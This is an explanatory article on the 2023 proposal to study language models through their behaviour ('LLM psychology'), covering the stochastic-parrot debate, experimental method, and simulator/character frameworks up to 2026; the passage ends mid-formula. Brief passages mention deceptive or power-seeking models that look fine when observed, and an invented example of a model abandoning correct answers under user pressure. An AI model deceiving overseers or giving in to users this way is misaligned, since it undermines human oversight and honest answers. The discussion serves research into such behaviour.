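# LLM psychology: the 2023 proposal to study language models through their behavior, and what followed

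## How the proposal began, 2022 to November 2023

LLM psychology, or model psychology, is the attempt to infer how a large language model works from its behavior. Quentin Feuillade--Montixi, a software and AI engineer, proposed it in November and December 2023 as a line of research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He set out the proposal in *Large Language Model Psychology*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, one of which he wrote with Pierre Peigné. Most of the work behind it dates from his time in SERI MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. He did not present the sequence as rigorous. Its stated aim was to draw attention to the approach and suggest things to try.

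A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Developers start with random values for the network's internal numbers, called weights. They then train it on a very large body of text, repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the text that actually came next more likely. A model with only this training is a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, so it can complete a half-written recipe, but it may follow a question with either an answer or more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further, typically on sample replies and people's ratings of its answers, until it responds in the role of an assistant. ChatGPT, the source of most of Feuillade--Montixi's examples, runs on chat models.

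People don't write a language model's weights by hand, and they can't tell what the model will do just by reading them. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model from the inside, using its weights and its activations (the numbers the network computes while processing a text). They often work with a simplified model or simplified data, alter one component and see how the output changes. Researchers in LLM psychology instead vary the text they give the model and study the text it produces, without examining its internals.

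### Earlier proposals

The idea predates the sequence. Buck Shlegeris (2022), who was doing interpretability work at the alignment organization Redwood Research, argued for it in a short forum post, *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*. He observed that people sometimes describe interpretability as neuroscience for machine learning models, but that empirical psychology is another way to study a brain. He wanted more people to try the psychological approach on language models, and offered to fund some of them for a few months.

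He imagined an investigator spending a lot of time with a model, writing text with its help and learning its quirks. The investigator would run small experiments, ideally on models of several sizes, such as testing whether the model correctly completes "Grass is green, egg yolk is". They would also change a passage and watch how the predictions changed, to try to find out where the model relies on a crude proxy and where it makes sense of the text more broadly. And they would look for natural-looking inputs that make the model do something bizarre.

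Shlegeris saw several uses for such a person. He was studying the internals of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and such work is much easier when someone can supply good examples of behavior that needs explaining. Investigators could also help build "scary demos", situations in which present models show mild versions of the deceptive or power-seeking behavior that alignment researchers fear from later ones. They might find inputs that lead a model to misbehave, so that developers could train against them. This would be harder with a deceptive model, whose visible behavior looks fine, and Shlegeris wrote that he would not want to rely on the technique to solve the whole problem.

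An academic version followed in March 2023, when Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart first posted *Machine Psychology*, a paper that has since grown to eight authors (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023). It proposes running LLMs through behavioral experiments of the kind that psychologists use on people. The paper distinguishes this from benchmarking, the usual practice of ranking models by their scores on standard tests. The experiments are meant to help researchers learn something about what lies behind a model's answers, and so predict how it will fail or cope with something new.

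Their reasons for studying behavior are partly practical. Users encounter a model's behavior directly, and it is often too complex to predict from what anyone currently knows about weights and activations. Many interesting behaviors appear only in models with billions of parameters, and behavioral methods work on these models much as they do on small ones. Outside academics can also use these methods on commercial models whose developers keep the internals secret.

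The August 2024 version of the paper requires each experiment to have a hypothesis that the model will do Y if it has capacity X, and Z if it doesn't. The experimenter then has to use a control condition to check whether Y could have some other cause. They also have to consider whether a failure to do Y really shows that X is absent, since people who can add still make mistakes in addition. Hagendorff and colleagues distrust the simplest method, which is to ask the model about itself. A model's answers to personality or morality questionnaires change with the wording of the prompt, so they describe the model only under that prompt.

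### The preface

In the November 2023 preface, Feuillade--Montixi makes the same comparison with more historical detail. In a footnote, Feuillade--Montixi credits Shlegeris as the probable source of the name "model psychology", having heard him use it in a talk at SERI MATS.

The argument rests on precedents from psychology and neuroscience. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed in behavioral studies that human memory is malleable and sometimes wrong. In 2005 the neuroscientists Yoko Okado and Craig Stark built on her findings and investigated what happens in the brain when memory goes wrong in this way. Neuroscience also informed psychology. After Giacomo Rizzolatti and his team reported mirror neurons in 1996, psychologists such as Paula Niedenthal studied how the body is involved in emotional concepts. The preface likens interpretability, which works from the bottom up, to neuroscience.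 Alignment research had no top-down counterpart, and interpretability alone might be too slow or too limited to keep pace with the models.

The memory case supports the claim that somebody has to notice a phenomenon before anyone can search for its mechanism. It is weaker evidence that LLMs call for the same division of labor. A neuroscientist cannot record every neuron in a living brain or rerun the same brain a thousand times with one connection cut, but an interpretability researcher with access to the weights can do the equivalent of both, which somewhat weakens the parallel. Hagendorff and colleagues give better reasons for a behavioral method. They cite the size of the models and the secrecy around them, and these reasons hold whether or not models resemble brains.

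The gap is also narrower than the preface suggests, because psychologists were already testing LLMs by late 2023. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, for example, had found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, showed some human cognitive biases. But there was no behavioral program aimed at alignment. The author acknowledged that he had learned his psychology and neuroscience from online sources over the previous year. He warned readers to expect oversimplifications and mistakes, though he hoped that a newcomer's view might be worth something.

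### GPT-4 and the stochastic parrot

Before explaining his method, Feuillade--Montixi wanted to address a reason for thinking there was nothing to study. He did so in the second post of the sequence, *The Stochastic Parrot Hypothesis is debatable for the last generation of LLMs* (Feuillade--Montixi and Peigné, 2023), dated November 7, 2023. Peigné wrote the discussion of how to test theory of mind and the passage on the "reversal curse". The rest is in Feuillade--Montixi's voice.

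The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is largely about the environmental impact of ever larger models and the biases in their training data. The paper describes a language model as combining pieces of text it has already seen "without any reference to meaning", as quoted in Quanta Magazine (2024). The 2023 post turns this into a claim about world models, which are internal representations of what things are in the environment, how they work and how they affect one another. Under the parrot hypothesis, as the post states it, an LLM may represent text very well and still have no robust model of the things the text is about.

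The post gives four kinds of evidence against this, all from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. For the puzzles and described scenes, it often compares GPT-4's answers with those of the older GPT-3.5.

The first concerns drawing. SVG is a format that describes a picture in code, so a blue circle is a line of text giving its center, radius and color. GPT-4 could write such code on request, for example to draw a dog and then add black spots to it. More surprisingly, it could also name an object from the code alone. Feuillade--Montixi tried about 15 simple objects, including a car and a fountain pen, and GPT-4 recognized them all. It had partial success with four more complex objects, mistaking an articulated desk lamp for a street light. He ran these tests on an older version, gpt-4-0613, because he wanted a model that had never seen images, and OpenAI had given ChatGPT the ability to read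 them that same day.

He named two ways the result could mislead. The text-only GPT-4 might have been a vision model with its image input switched off, or its training data might have included a lot of labeled SVG code. A third possibility is that GPT-4 did better because it had produced the drawings itself. He edited them by hand to make a match with the training data less likely, but a model may still recognize drawings in its own style more easily than others. Drawings by human illustrators would have made a better test.

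The second kind of evidence comes from absurd estimation questions. GPT-4 estimated how large a gorilla would have to be to fling a car into space, how many parrots it would take to make a noise audible 500 kilometers away, and how many human-sized ants could lift the Great Pyramid of Giza if it were made of cotton candy. It had to combine facts about materials, weight and force that had probably never appeared together in one text. It also did the arithmetic without a calculator, including a good approximation to the cube root of 3.11 million (about 146). The post acknowledges that the training data may have contained many similar puzzles. The questions also have no answer key, so a reader can judge only whether the steps look sensible, and a model that was only very good at imitating text could produce such steps too.

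Theory of mind, the third subject, is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others. The post cites a small study that put GPT-4 at the level of a seven-year-old and adds the author's own puzzle, in which the reader has to work out what one character was thinking from the reaction of another, who is a telepath. Of 13 people, 5 solved it. GPT-4 also solved it, but GPT-3.5 did not. In some easier scenarios adapted from published tests, both models handled a third-order belief (what one person thinks another thinks a third believes) and a double bluff, but only GPT-4 handled a fourth-order belief.

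An appendix adds the eye test, in which the subject names the emotion shown in a photograph of a pair of eyes. Feuillade--Montixi scored 24 out of 37, and GPT-4-V, the version of GPT-4 with image input, scored 25. One person is a weak baseline and the one-point difference is negligible, but the result puts the model close to an ordinary human score on that test.

Peigné distinguished two kinds of theory-of-mind test. Most are *ex ante*, meaning the subject has to predict what a character will do and explain why. The telepath puzzle is *ex post*, meaning the character has already reacted and the subject only has to explain the reaction. Peigné preferred *ex post* tests because prediction takes more than an understanding of minds. Someone may understand why a friend walked out of a party without having predicted it. A model that predicts badly therefore has a weaker world model than it could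 have, but its failure does not show that it has no world model.

This is reasonable, but it guards against one error by risking another. Any fluent writer can easily explain things after the event, and language models are fluent. The telepath puzzle partly avoids this problem because it has a definite solution that most people missed. An *ex post* test without such a solution would be much less useful.

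Feuillade--Montixi thought his fourth argument was the strongest. GPT-4 read a scene in which something happens, then answered a question about a consequence that the text never mentions. In one scene, the wind picks up during a day at the beach, and the question is how the narrator feels. GPT-4 inferred what the wind had done to the picnic. Other scenes involved a tennis ball, a cup of tea going cold and a pan of lentils. Feuillade--Montixi followed three rules in writing the scenes. Each had to contain irrelevant objects, so that it was not obvious what the event would affect. The event had to be indirect or implied, like the passing of time. The final question had to concern a later effect in the chain of consequences, so he asked about the narrator's mood rather than the picnic.

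Those rules make this the closest thing in the post to a designed experiment. They rule out some shallow strategies, such as repeating whichever object the text mentioned last. He reports that he tried every example in the post at least 10 times and that GPT-4 succeeded each time. The repetition shows that the successes were not luck, which is a risk when a model samples its words at random. It does not show how often GPT-4 would succeed on scenes written by someone else, because he also says that he published only the most interesting scenarios. The post also has no control in the sense of Hagendorff and colleagues, such as a matched scene in which the wind blows but there is nothing for it to move. GPT-3.5 is not such a control. Its failures show that GPT-4 was better, but more training data would explain that about as well as a richer world model.

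### The reversal curse

Peigné's other passage discusses a finding that seems to support the view of LLMs as parrots. Another team had reported in 2023 that LLMs that learn "A is B" in training do not thereby learn "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. A model that has learned that X is the daughter of Y may still be unable to name Y's child, which a system that understood what a daughter is should be able to do.

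Peigné treats this as a problem of storage. GPT-4 easily draws the reverse conclusion when the statement about X and Y is in the prompt, so it does grasp the relation, but it fails to retrieve a fact that training stored in only one direction. He guesses that this happens because information in these networks flows one way, from earlier layers to later ones. If the earlier layers store facts and the later ones reason about relations, the later layers cannot reorganize the facts. He suggests checking this with two interpretability techniques. The logit lens shows what the network would predict at each intermediate layer, and causal scrubbing tests a proposed mechanism by swapping activations that should not matter. In this post he follows the preface's recommendation on a small scale, using a pattern in behavior to show people who study internals where to look.

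A commenter, VeritableCB, was unpersuaded and considered the curse a textbook case of parroting. In his view, the model knows that Tom Cruise is his mother's son only because that fact appears in plenty of text. This describes recall from training well enough, but it doesn't explain the successes with facts that first appear in the prompt, which are the basis of Peigné's argument. VeritableCB's broader objection is harder to answer. He wrote that the researchers who coined the phrase knew that models could draw pictures and solve problems, and that the real test is a type of reasoning that nobody has ever written down.

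### Objections and replies

It is hard to establish whether anything in the post was new to GPT-4, because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data. The commenter Davidmanheim thought the post correct but pointed out that much of it depends on guesses about what the model had never seen. OpenAI might even have taken questions that users put to earlier models, paid people to write good answers and trained GPT-4 on those. Feuillade--Montixi agreed in part and replied that the fourth argument was the safest, since he had invented the scenes himself and had found no similar study, though he admitted that he had not searched much.

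Another commenter, lenivchick, argued that "truly understanding" has no agreed definition, so a skeptic can always say that a given success does not count. He thought "world model" was also a vague term, and asked whether knowing that one word often follows another counts as a very primitive world model. He wanted anyone who calls LLMs parrots to give a criterion for understanding based on a model's structure or behavior, and to explain why brains meet it and LLMs do not.

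Feuillade--Montixi did not answer him directly. He told a different commenter that being a stochastic parrot is a matter of degree, that people do it too (he does when tired), and that GPT-4 was roughly 75% of the way from pure parrot to human. He called this figure an impression and had no scale behind it. The post asks for someone to develop a measure. Without one, his position is close to lenivchick's, because neither offers a test for when the word "parrot" applies.

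LLM psychology also probably did not need to win this argument, because researchers could study a model's behavior even if the parrot hypothesis were true. Feuillade--Montixi and Peigné conclude only that the hypothesis is a poor reason to dismiss the field, which follows even if their evidence is weak. Shlegeris had already listed where a model uses proxies and where it makes sense of text as something for an investigator to find out.

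### The parrot dispute in 2026

People still argue over the "stochastic parrot" analogy, though the models have changed greatly. Salvaggio (2026) calls it "increasingly contested" and notes that two of its originators, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, each published an update that year. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) attributes the argument's persistence to the label covering at least seven different claims. In the post's assessment, the claim that an LLM is only a table of which words tend to follow others is dead. The claim that its competence is brittle pattern-matching, which would fail on unfamiliar material, is dying or dead now that models reason at expert level in research mathematics. But some people mean that real language use requires a speaker whom others can hold to account, and no test result bears on that. The four arguments of 2023 were aimed mainly at the brittleness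 claim, and later models are much stronger evidence against it than a few picnic scenes could be.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in their *Nature* piece *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* lists the claims that language models are parrots and that they lack a world model among the objections Chen, Belkin and colleagues reject. Bender has moved the dispute toward language. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to describe these systems by what people build and use them to do, and to drop metaphors about cognition, which would presumably include "LLM psychology".

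## The method proposed in December 2023

The parrot post was about whether GPT-4's behavior is worth studying. A month later, on December 5, 2023, Feuillade--Montixi published *Studying The Alien Mind*, the sequence's main post on method, about how to study that behavior. Nicholas Kees Dupuis, an independent AI safety researcher whom Feuillade--Montixi thanks for mentoring him, was probably a co-author. An audio edition credits only Feuillade--Montixi, but the text uses "we" throughout, and LessWrong also lists the post on Dupuis's page, under the name NicholasKees.

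Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis treated LLMs as "alien minds" (one reader disputed the word "mind"), which learned from human writing but work in ways foreign to us. They wanted to infer the hidden variables that produce the models' behavior, as a psychologist infers a memory that nobody can see, and not just catalog odd behaviors. People have been trying to do this with animals since the nineteenth century, so the two looked to that research for methods to copy and mistakes to avoid.

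### Experiments and field study

An experimental psychologist controls as many conditions as possible to test a specific hypothesis. Such experiments showed that scrub jays, birds that hide food and retrieve it later, remember when they hid each item as well as where. Scientists had previously thought that only humans had this kind of memory. Watching jays in the wild could hardly have settled the matter, because a bird that goes to its freshest food might just be smelling it. But experimenters learn little beyond the answer to their original question. Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis call this a loss of "bandwidth", the amount of information that passes between the animal and the researcher.

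Field study yields more information than laboratory work but gives the researcher less control. The researcher spends months or years among animals where they live, interfering little and recording as much as possible. Jane Goodall studied chimpanzees in Tanzania this way. In 1960 she saw them using sticks to get termites out of their mounds, at a time when most scientists believed that only humans used tools. Laboratory researchers were unlikely to discover this. According to the magazine Asterisk, the behaviorists, who refused to explain behavior by thoughts or feelings, mostly tested simple acts such as pressing a lever, and their methods made anything more complicated hard to notice. But Goodall was close to the chimpanzees and fairly comfortable interpreting them through her own feelings, and critics called her sentimental.

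Research on wolves shows how a controlled setting can mislead. The biologist L. David Mech popularized the idea of the "alpha wolf" that dominates its pack. After decades of watching wild wolves, he rejected the idea because wild packs did not have the dominance hierarchies that researchers had found in captivity. The earlier studies may have described captive wolves correctly. The mistake was to assume that wild wolves behave the same way, and measuring the captive wolves more carefully would not have revealed it.

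Field study of an LLM means long, open-ended interaction with it to find behavior nobody had thought to test for. Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis thought that AI researchers neglected field study, partly out of a justified fear of reading too much into what a model writes. They wanted it to supply material for experiments and for interpretability. Carrigan's *Naturalism in the study of LLMs* takes up a similar proposal from Larissa Schiavo, to observe models in their natural environment and take notes. Schiavo also gives Goodall as an example.

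The comparison with Goodall is loose, however. She could sit and watch, but a language model does nothing until someone gives it text, and whatever a researcher writes becomes part of what the model responds to. The nearest equivalent to watching would be reading ordinary users' conversations, which mostly only the companies that run the models have.

Asterisk uses the story of Clever Hans to illustrate a related problem. The horse seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the face and posture of whoever asked the question. LLMs are good at picking up what a user wants, so people may fool themselves even more easily with them. Janus, a couple who write under one name and have spent a great deal of time with LLMs, told the magazine that a researcher's beliefs about a model will affect everything the researcher writes to it, and therefore its replies. A model may give simple answers or appear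 conscious, depending on which the researcher expects.

Irene Pepperberg's work is probably a closer parallel than Goodall's. She spent about 30 years teaching one parrot, Alex, and running experiments on him, so she knew him well. Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis mention her as a case between their two categories.

### Why models should be easier to study than animals

Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis expected LLM psychology to be much more successful than the study of animals and people has been, because researchers can do things with a model that they can't do with a living subject.

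Psychologists often fail to reproduce each other's results, partly because a subject's mood, childhood or even the smell of the room may affect how the subject behaves. But a researcher with a copy of a model can repeat an experiment exactly by fixing the text the model receives, its version and its sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into its choice of words. The model also keeps no memory of earlier runs, so the thousandth run of a prompt starts from the same state as the first, whereas a rat may remember a maze it ran yesterday.

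Samples are also quick and cheap to collect. Animal studies are slow and expensive, so they often use few subjects, and rare or complicated situations are hard to stage. With a model, the researcher can describe the situation in text and run it hundreds of times with little supervision.

Prompt branching uses both advantages. When a model does something interesting, the researcher saves the text that led up to it, changes one feature and runs the model again. They can keep making smaller changes until they know which features matter. Animal researchers have to guess the relevant variables beforehand and assign a separate group of animals to each version of the experiment, and they can't recover anything they didn't think to measure. With branching, a researcher can form a hypothesis after seeing the behavior and still go back to test it. However, changing one feature at a time can miss features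 that matter only in combination.

Researchers can apply the same idea to training by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training. This can show when a behavior first appeared, even if nobody had planned to look for it. Developers can also train one model with certain examples and another without them, then compare the two. Psychologists can't raise the same child twice to make such a comparison. But training a large model from the beginning is very expensive, so the comparison is most practical with small models or with the later, cheaper stages of training.

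Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis admit that exact replay often fails in practice. Many researchers can reach a model only through an API, a company's online service for sending text to it. The company may change the weights without warning or add hidden text to the prompt, so someone who repeats a test a month later may be testing something different. Hagendorff and colleagues had recommended behavioral methods partly because outsiders can use them on commercial models. Outsiders still can, but they have less of the control that is supposed to make LLMs such good subjects.

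Results may also not generalize far. A perfect replay shows only that a result holds for one prompt, one model and one group of settings. The post suggests that researchers might do better to limit their conclusions to the conditions they tested. This is prudent, but alignment researchers mostly want to know what a model will do in situations nobody has tested, so a field that always followed the advice would be of limited use to them.

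In 2023, LLM researchers had no ethical guidelines or laws to follow. Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis did not claim to know whether any were needed, but they considered the question very important. In earlier research on behavior, Ivan Pavlov operated on dogs to measure their saliva, and B. F. Skinner used deprivation and electric shocks on pigeons and rats. If models can suffer, the low cost of experiments could let researchers cause suffering on an unprecedented scale.

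### Exploring, then testing

The post divides research into two stages. The first is to collect observations, as the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the movements of the planets before Johannes Kepler worked out the laws behind them. The second is to form hypotheses and test them rigorously. Branching brings the stages closer together, because a researcher can try an idea minutes after having it and take only the promising variables into a large experiment. The post's example is a study of when a chat model refuses a request. The researcher varies the request and looks for patterns in the responses.

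An invented example shows how the stages differ. Suppose a chat model answers a geography question correctly but sometimes drops the answer when the user objects. A researcher saves the conversation up to the objection and writes two versions of the objection. In one the user is certain that the answer is wrong, and in the other the user mildly wonders whether it is. The researcher runs each version 50 times. The model drops its answer in 30 runs (60%) with the confident objection and 12 runs (24%) with the mild one.

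The difference is 36 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if someone repeated the whole test, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 50) ≈ 0.092,

or about 9 points. A rough 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors either side of the result, from about 18 to 54 points. If the researcher had planned this one comparison in advance, chance would be a poor explanation for the gap.

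But suppose they had tried 20 changes to the objection, including its length, politeness and spelling, and reported only the one with the largest gap. Even if none of the 20 had any effect, the probability that at least one would show a gap of two standard errors or more is about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A gap of 36 points is about four standard errors, so it is probably real even after a search of this size. The true effect may be smaller than 36 points, though, because the largest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate. The researcher should therefore settle on the wordings and write down a prediction before collecting new runs to test it.

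Running the same conversation more times would not be enough, because all 100 runs used one question and one wording of each objection. The standard error therefore covers only the randomness in the model's replies. The model's confidence in that one fact may have been unusually low, or the confident objection may have been longer. A good second stage would use perhaps 40 new questions and several wordings of each type of objection, matched for length.

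Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis want researchers to follow exploration with experiments at scale. But they don't discuss how to account for the number of variations a researcher tries while exploring, or warn that the data that suggested a hypothesis cannot also confirm it. This problem is more serious for LLM psychology than for animal research, because a researcher can easily try a hundred variations in an afternoon.

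### Species-specific tests

Even a carefully controlled experiment may be a bad test of a particular animal. Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis take their example from the primatologist Frans de Waal. Nonhuman primates are excellent at recognizing one another, but scientists had tested them mostly on human faces and concluded that humans were much better at identifying faces. When de Waal asked a pioneer of this research why nobody had tried anything else, the pioneer answered that human faces differ so much that a primate unable to tell them apart would surely fail with its own species too.

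Asterisk has a similar story about gibbons, which ignored tools that researchers had laid on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons readily used them.

A researcher designing such a test for an LLM has to consider what its developers trained it to do. According to the post, predicting how a text continues is something like an LLM's natural habitat. In an early paper on GPT-3, OpenAI tested a base model by asking it questions, although the model had learned only to continue internet text. The blogger nostalgebraist compared this to reporting the IQ of a superintelligent alien that took the test while very drunk and playing eight games of chess. When a base model gives a wrong answer, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be predicting, perhaps accurately, that such a text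 would contain a wrong answer.

Better prompts can make a large difference. Asterisk notes that GPT-3 often failed at math word problems but could write out the steps and reach the right answer if the user added "Let's think step by step". A model like GPT-3 could work through a problem only in its own output, so the added sentence helped it in roughly the way the hanging tools helped the gibbons.

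The post criticizes an Anthropic study on the same grounds. The study had found that further training on human feedback made a model more likely to support gun rights, hold liberal political views and subscribe to Buddhism and several other religions. Anthropic's researchers measured this by asking the model whether it would say a given statement. Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis objected that asking a question changes what the model expects a typical answer to be, and that most of the model's training had nothing to do with answering questions. With the right prompt, even a chat model can produce a character with quite different views. They concluded that it makes no sense to study an LLM as if it had one coherent personality.

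This is a good reason not to treat a model's answers as its settled beliefs, and Hagendorff and colleagues distrust questionnaires for much the same reason. It is a weaker objection to Anthropic's comparison. If the questions were the same before and after the training, their wording alone cannot explain why the answers changed, so the training must have changed at least how the model answers those questions. Developers also train chat models to answer users, which makes a questionnaire much less foreign to a chat model than to a base model. Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis insist that a chat model is still a predictor, with narrower expectations about how the text will continue. That affects how a researcher should interpret the answers, but it does not make them useless.

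AI researchers are still interested in how psychologists study unfamiliar minds. The abstract of *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, a 2025 talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, recommends experimental methods used to study babies and animals. AI systems beat people on many benchmarks but struggle, in ways people do not, with real tasks that need the same abilities. The speaker suspected that this is partly because AI researchers have neglected well-founded ways of testing cognition.

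### How readers responded

By December 2025 the post had 80 points (LessWrong's measure of readers' votes) and 10 comments, while the parrot post had 52 points and 21 comments. Feuillade--Montixi has kept the comparison with animals, and his author page describes his interest as "Model Ethology", after ethology, the study of animal behavior.

The case for field study also reached people who work on evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do or are inclined to do. In January 2024 the LessWrong author Jozdien recommended the post in *The case for more ambitious language model evals*. One of Jozdien's examples was a story about Eric Drexler, who tried using the base version of GPT-4 as a writing assistant and found that it could identify him from his draft. Most evaluations give chat models specified tasks, so they would probably miss an ability like this. Jozdien thought that conventional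 experiments might eventually find such abilities, but that open-ended exploration would find them sooner, which matters when models are improving quickly. The Drexler story is second-hand, so it is better evidence that exploration produces surprising leads than that base models can reliably identify authors.

One commenter on *Studying The Alien Mind* liked the prospect of discovering abilities without having to think of each one first, but expected the work to be harder than human psychology. Psychologists know from their own lives what it is like to be human, and they have centuries of novels and plays to suggest what to study, but nobody has that background for LLMs. Findings might also be brittle, changing with the base model, the later training or the text placed before the user's prompt. If behavior depended on the exact words in some apparently illogical way, researchers could end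 up with plenty of data they couldn't interpret.

The same commenter worried that researchers could easily keep finding support for their pet theories, because when experiments take almost no effort, most of the work is interpreting results. The commenter thought this might apply to the post itself, which describes a model's outputs as "shadows" of a hidden pattern that the model infers from the context. That picture could limit which experiments people think of trying. The commenter thought the field would need "epistemology on steroids", meaning unusual care about how researchers form their beliefs.

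Another reader, responding after the parrot post, had asked that the rest of the sequence include a stated goal for the research, an evaluation of each hypothesis against that goal, and controlled measurements as well as examples. If the goal was to predict what models can do, the reader said, researchers should list a range of abilities and predict which ones a model would have before measuring anything, and ideally before its release. The reader thought psychology was most useful when it made quantitative predictions, as in cognitive behavioral therapy, and less useful when it relied on personal experience with the subject, as Freud did.

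*Studying The Alien Mind* goes only a little way toward this. It states a goal of building models of LLM cognition that explain behavior and make the risks from advanced AI less confusing. But it gives no way to tell whether research has made progress toward that goal, and it contains no controlled measurements. Its example about refusals lists patterns without counts. *Large Language Model Psychology* was meant to interest people in the approach, though, and the two-stage plan leaves room for rigorous experiments later. The most useful addition would have been predictions made in advance. Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis could have published a list of abilities they expected the next major model to have or lack, then checked it after the release. This would have taken little effort and been a better test than the parrot post's scenes, because they could not have chosen the cases after seeing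 the results.

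## Model or character: the dispute of 2023 and work up to 2026

Feuillade--Montixi and Dupuis distinguished an LLM from the characters it produces, and objected to personality questionnaires for that reason. An LLM continues a text by inferring from the context what kind of text it is and who is speaking. The text it produces often reads as the words of one consistent character, such as a polite assistant or the villain of a story. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether a result, such as a wrong answer, is evidence about the LLM or about the character.

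The framework comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 post by Janus. Janus called the LLM a simulator and the characters simulacra. One simulator can produce many characters who disagree, so a character's opinions are not necessarily the simulator's, and the simulator may not have any opinions.

### The word "mind"

A commenter on *Studying The Alien Mind* objected to calling the simulator a mind, even an alien one, because the word implies that it has goals. The commenter argued that a simulator predicts what comes next but doesn't try to change its surroundings to make its predictions come true, and that only the many characters it simulates have minds. The commenter compared the LLM to a stage and the characters to animatronic actors, built to copy people closely but imperfectly. Psychologists who found that such an actor behaved like a person would learn only that it was a good copy. The commenter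 thought it would be more interesting to study where the copy fails, but expected failures to become rarer as LLMs improved.

Feuillade--Montixi replied that people also present different selves to their families and to an audience, yet we still think of each person as having one mind. He thought chat models might have goals, because their training involves rewards whose effects are hard to determine. He agreed that errors unlike human ones were worth studying as evidence about the simulator, but he doubted that they would become rarer soon. He also thought the doll was too fixed an image and suggested an "animatronic metamorph", which changes shape with its context.

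The comparison with people assumes the point in dispute. Someone who behaves differently at home and at work remembers both places and makes plans that cover both, but nobody had shown that anything in an LLM connects its characters in this way. Feuillade--Montixi also described next-word prediction as a base model's goal, but a system can be trained to predict accurately without having a goal, just as a weather model forecasts rain without trying to cause it.

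In a later reply he said he would use "cognition" instead of "mind", because nobody could yet tell whether there were only actors on the stage or also a puppeteer behind them. He added that his intuitions came mostly from chat models, and that it made no sense to look for a puppeteer in the base models of the time.

### Errors without a speaker

Readers had already disputed the scope of the field in November 2023. Feuillade--Montixi had defined model psychology as the study of how LLMs simulate "agentic entities", meaning characters that act and pursue aims. One commenter thought this too narrow. Suppose a researcher gives a model the record of a Python session that sets x to about 0.98 and y to about 0.75 and ends with the input x + y, and the model continues with the wrong number. The commenter asked whether the Python character had made a mistake. It seems more natural to blame the LLM's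 arithmetic, and the error might reveal something about how the LLM predicts.

Feuillade--Montixi answered that such predictions were interesting but outside his field, which he had limited to agent-like characters because he thought they raised the most interesting and frightening questions. He added that when a user asks ChatGPT for a sum, the character ChatGPT still gives the answer, so a researcher would have to try many characters to find out what the LLM itself can do. He thought characters usually had the same ability at math but differed in subjects such as biology and cooking. As evidence, he mentioned that GPT-4's test scores varied with the language of the questions, since he considered changing the language one way to change the character. But GPT-4 may have been trained on less text in some languages, which would lower its scores in those languages regardless of the character.

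The restriction also fits badly with the rest of his work. Peigné's discussion of the reversal curse was about how an LLM stores facts, whichever character is speaking. In the dispute over "mind" a month later, Feuillade--Montixi defended LLM psychology as a way to study the simulator through its unusual errors, which would include errors like the one in the Python session.

### Kulveit's three layers

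In 2023 the characters seemed easy to swap. *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* (Kulveit, 2024) gave the assistant a more privileged position. Alignment researcher Jan Kulveit posted it on December 26, 2024, and wrote it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's chat model. It describes models such as Claude, whose developers deliberately train them to have a certain character. The post became much more popular than the 2023 posts, with 276 points on LessWrong's *AI Psychology* page.

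The surface layer consists of near-reflexes, such as stock disclaimers and "That's an interesting point". Kulveit compared these to a diner answering "you too" when a waiter says "enjoy your meal". The character layer below it holds the assistant's steady traits and intentions. The predictive ground layer, at the bottom, learned from a huge body of human writing and can model anything in it, from politicians to computer terminals. In a conversation with Claude, it models both Claude and the user. Kulveit thought this layer had no values in the way characters do.

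Kulveit expected the character to be stable because departures from it are improbable. Near the end of *The Lord of the Rings*, a reader doesn't expect Gandalf to announce that magic is superstition and Gondor should industrialize. Similarly, a predictor that has learned Claude's character will assign little probability to text that doesn't fit it. The character can override a reflex once the user has supplied more context, and a very long context that points to a different character can override Claude's. Kulveit's model also implies that role-play will be incomplete. He wrote that when Claude plays Socrates, it is still distinctly like Claude.

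The claim about Socrates could be tested by asking several chat models to play the same historical figures, removing the names, and seeing whether judges can identify the model. Kulveit instead based his account on long experience with the models. He warned that no tools existed to verify it and that the boundaries between layers blur in practice. Another Claude model made up some of the sample conversations, so those are illustrations rather than observations. He also worried that describing an LLM as having these layers might lead it to behave as though it did.

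Readers asked how Kulveit's model differed from Janus's simulator and simulacra. One suggested that character training only makes one character much more likely, so the LLM could still switch to any other. A year later, Kulveit complained that people kept reducing his model to *Simulators*. He thought it had become clearer that the assistant is deeper than an ordinary role. He noted that a human brain can also imagine many people, but one of them is the default and can steer the rest.

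### The persona selection model

Anthropic researchers gave the idea a more testable form in February 2026. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposed that an LLM learns to simulate many characters during its first training on text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The researchers did not claim the idea was new, and cited Janus among others. They contributed by collecting the evidence and stating what the idea predicts about training.

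Suppose a developer trains a model to give reply y to message x. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would say y in response to x, and predict that the training will make the Assistant more like that character. In a strict version of the idea, training works like Bayes' rule:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character).

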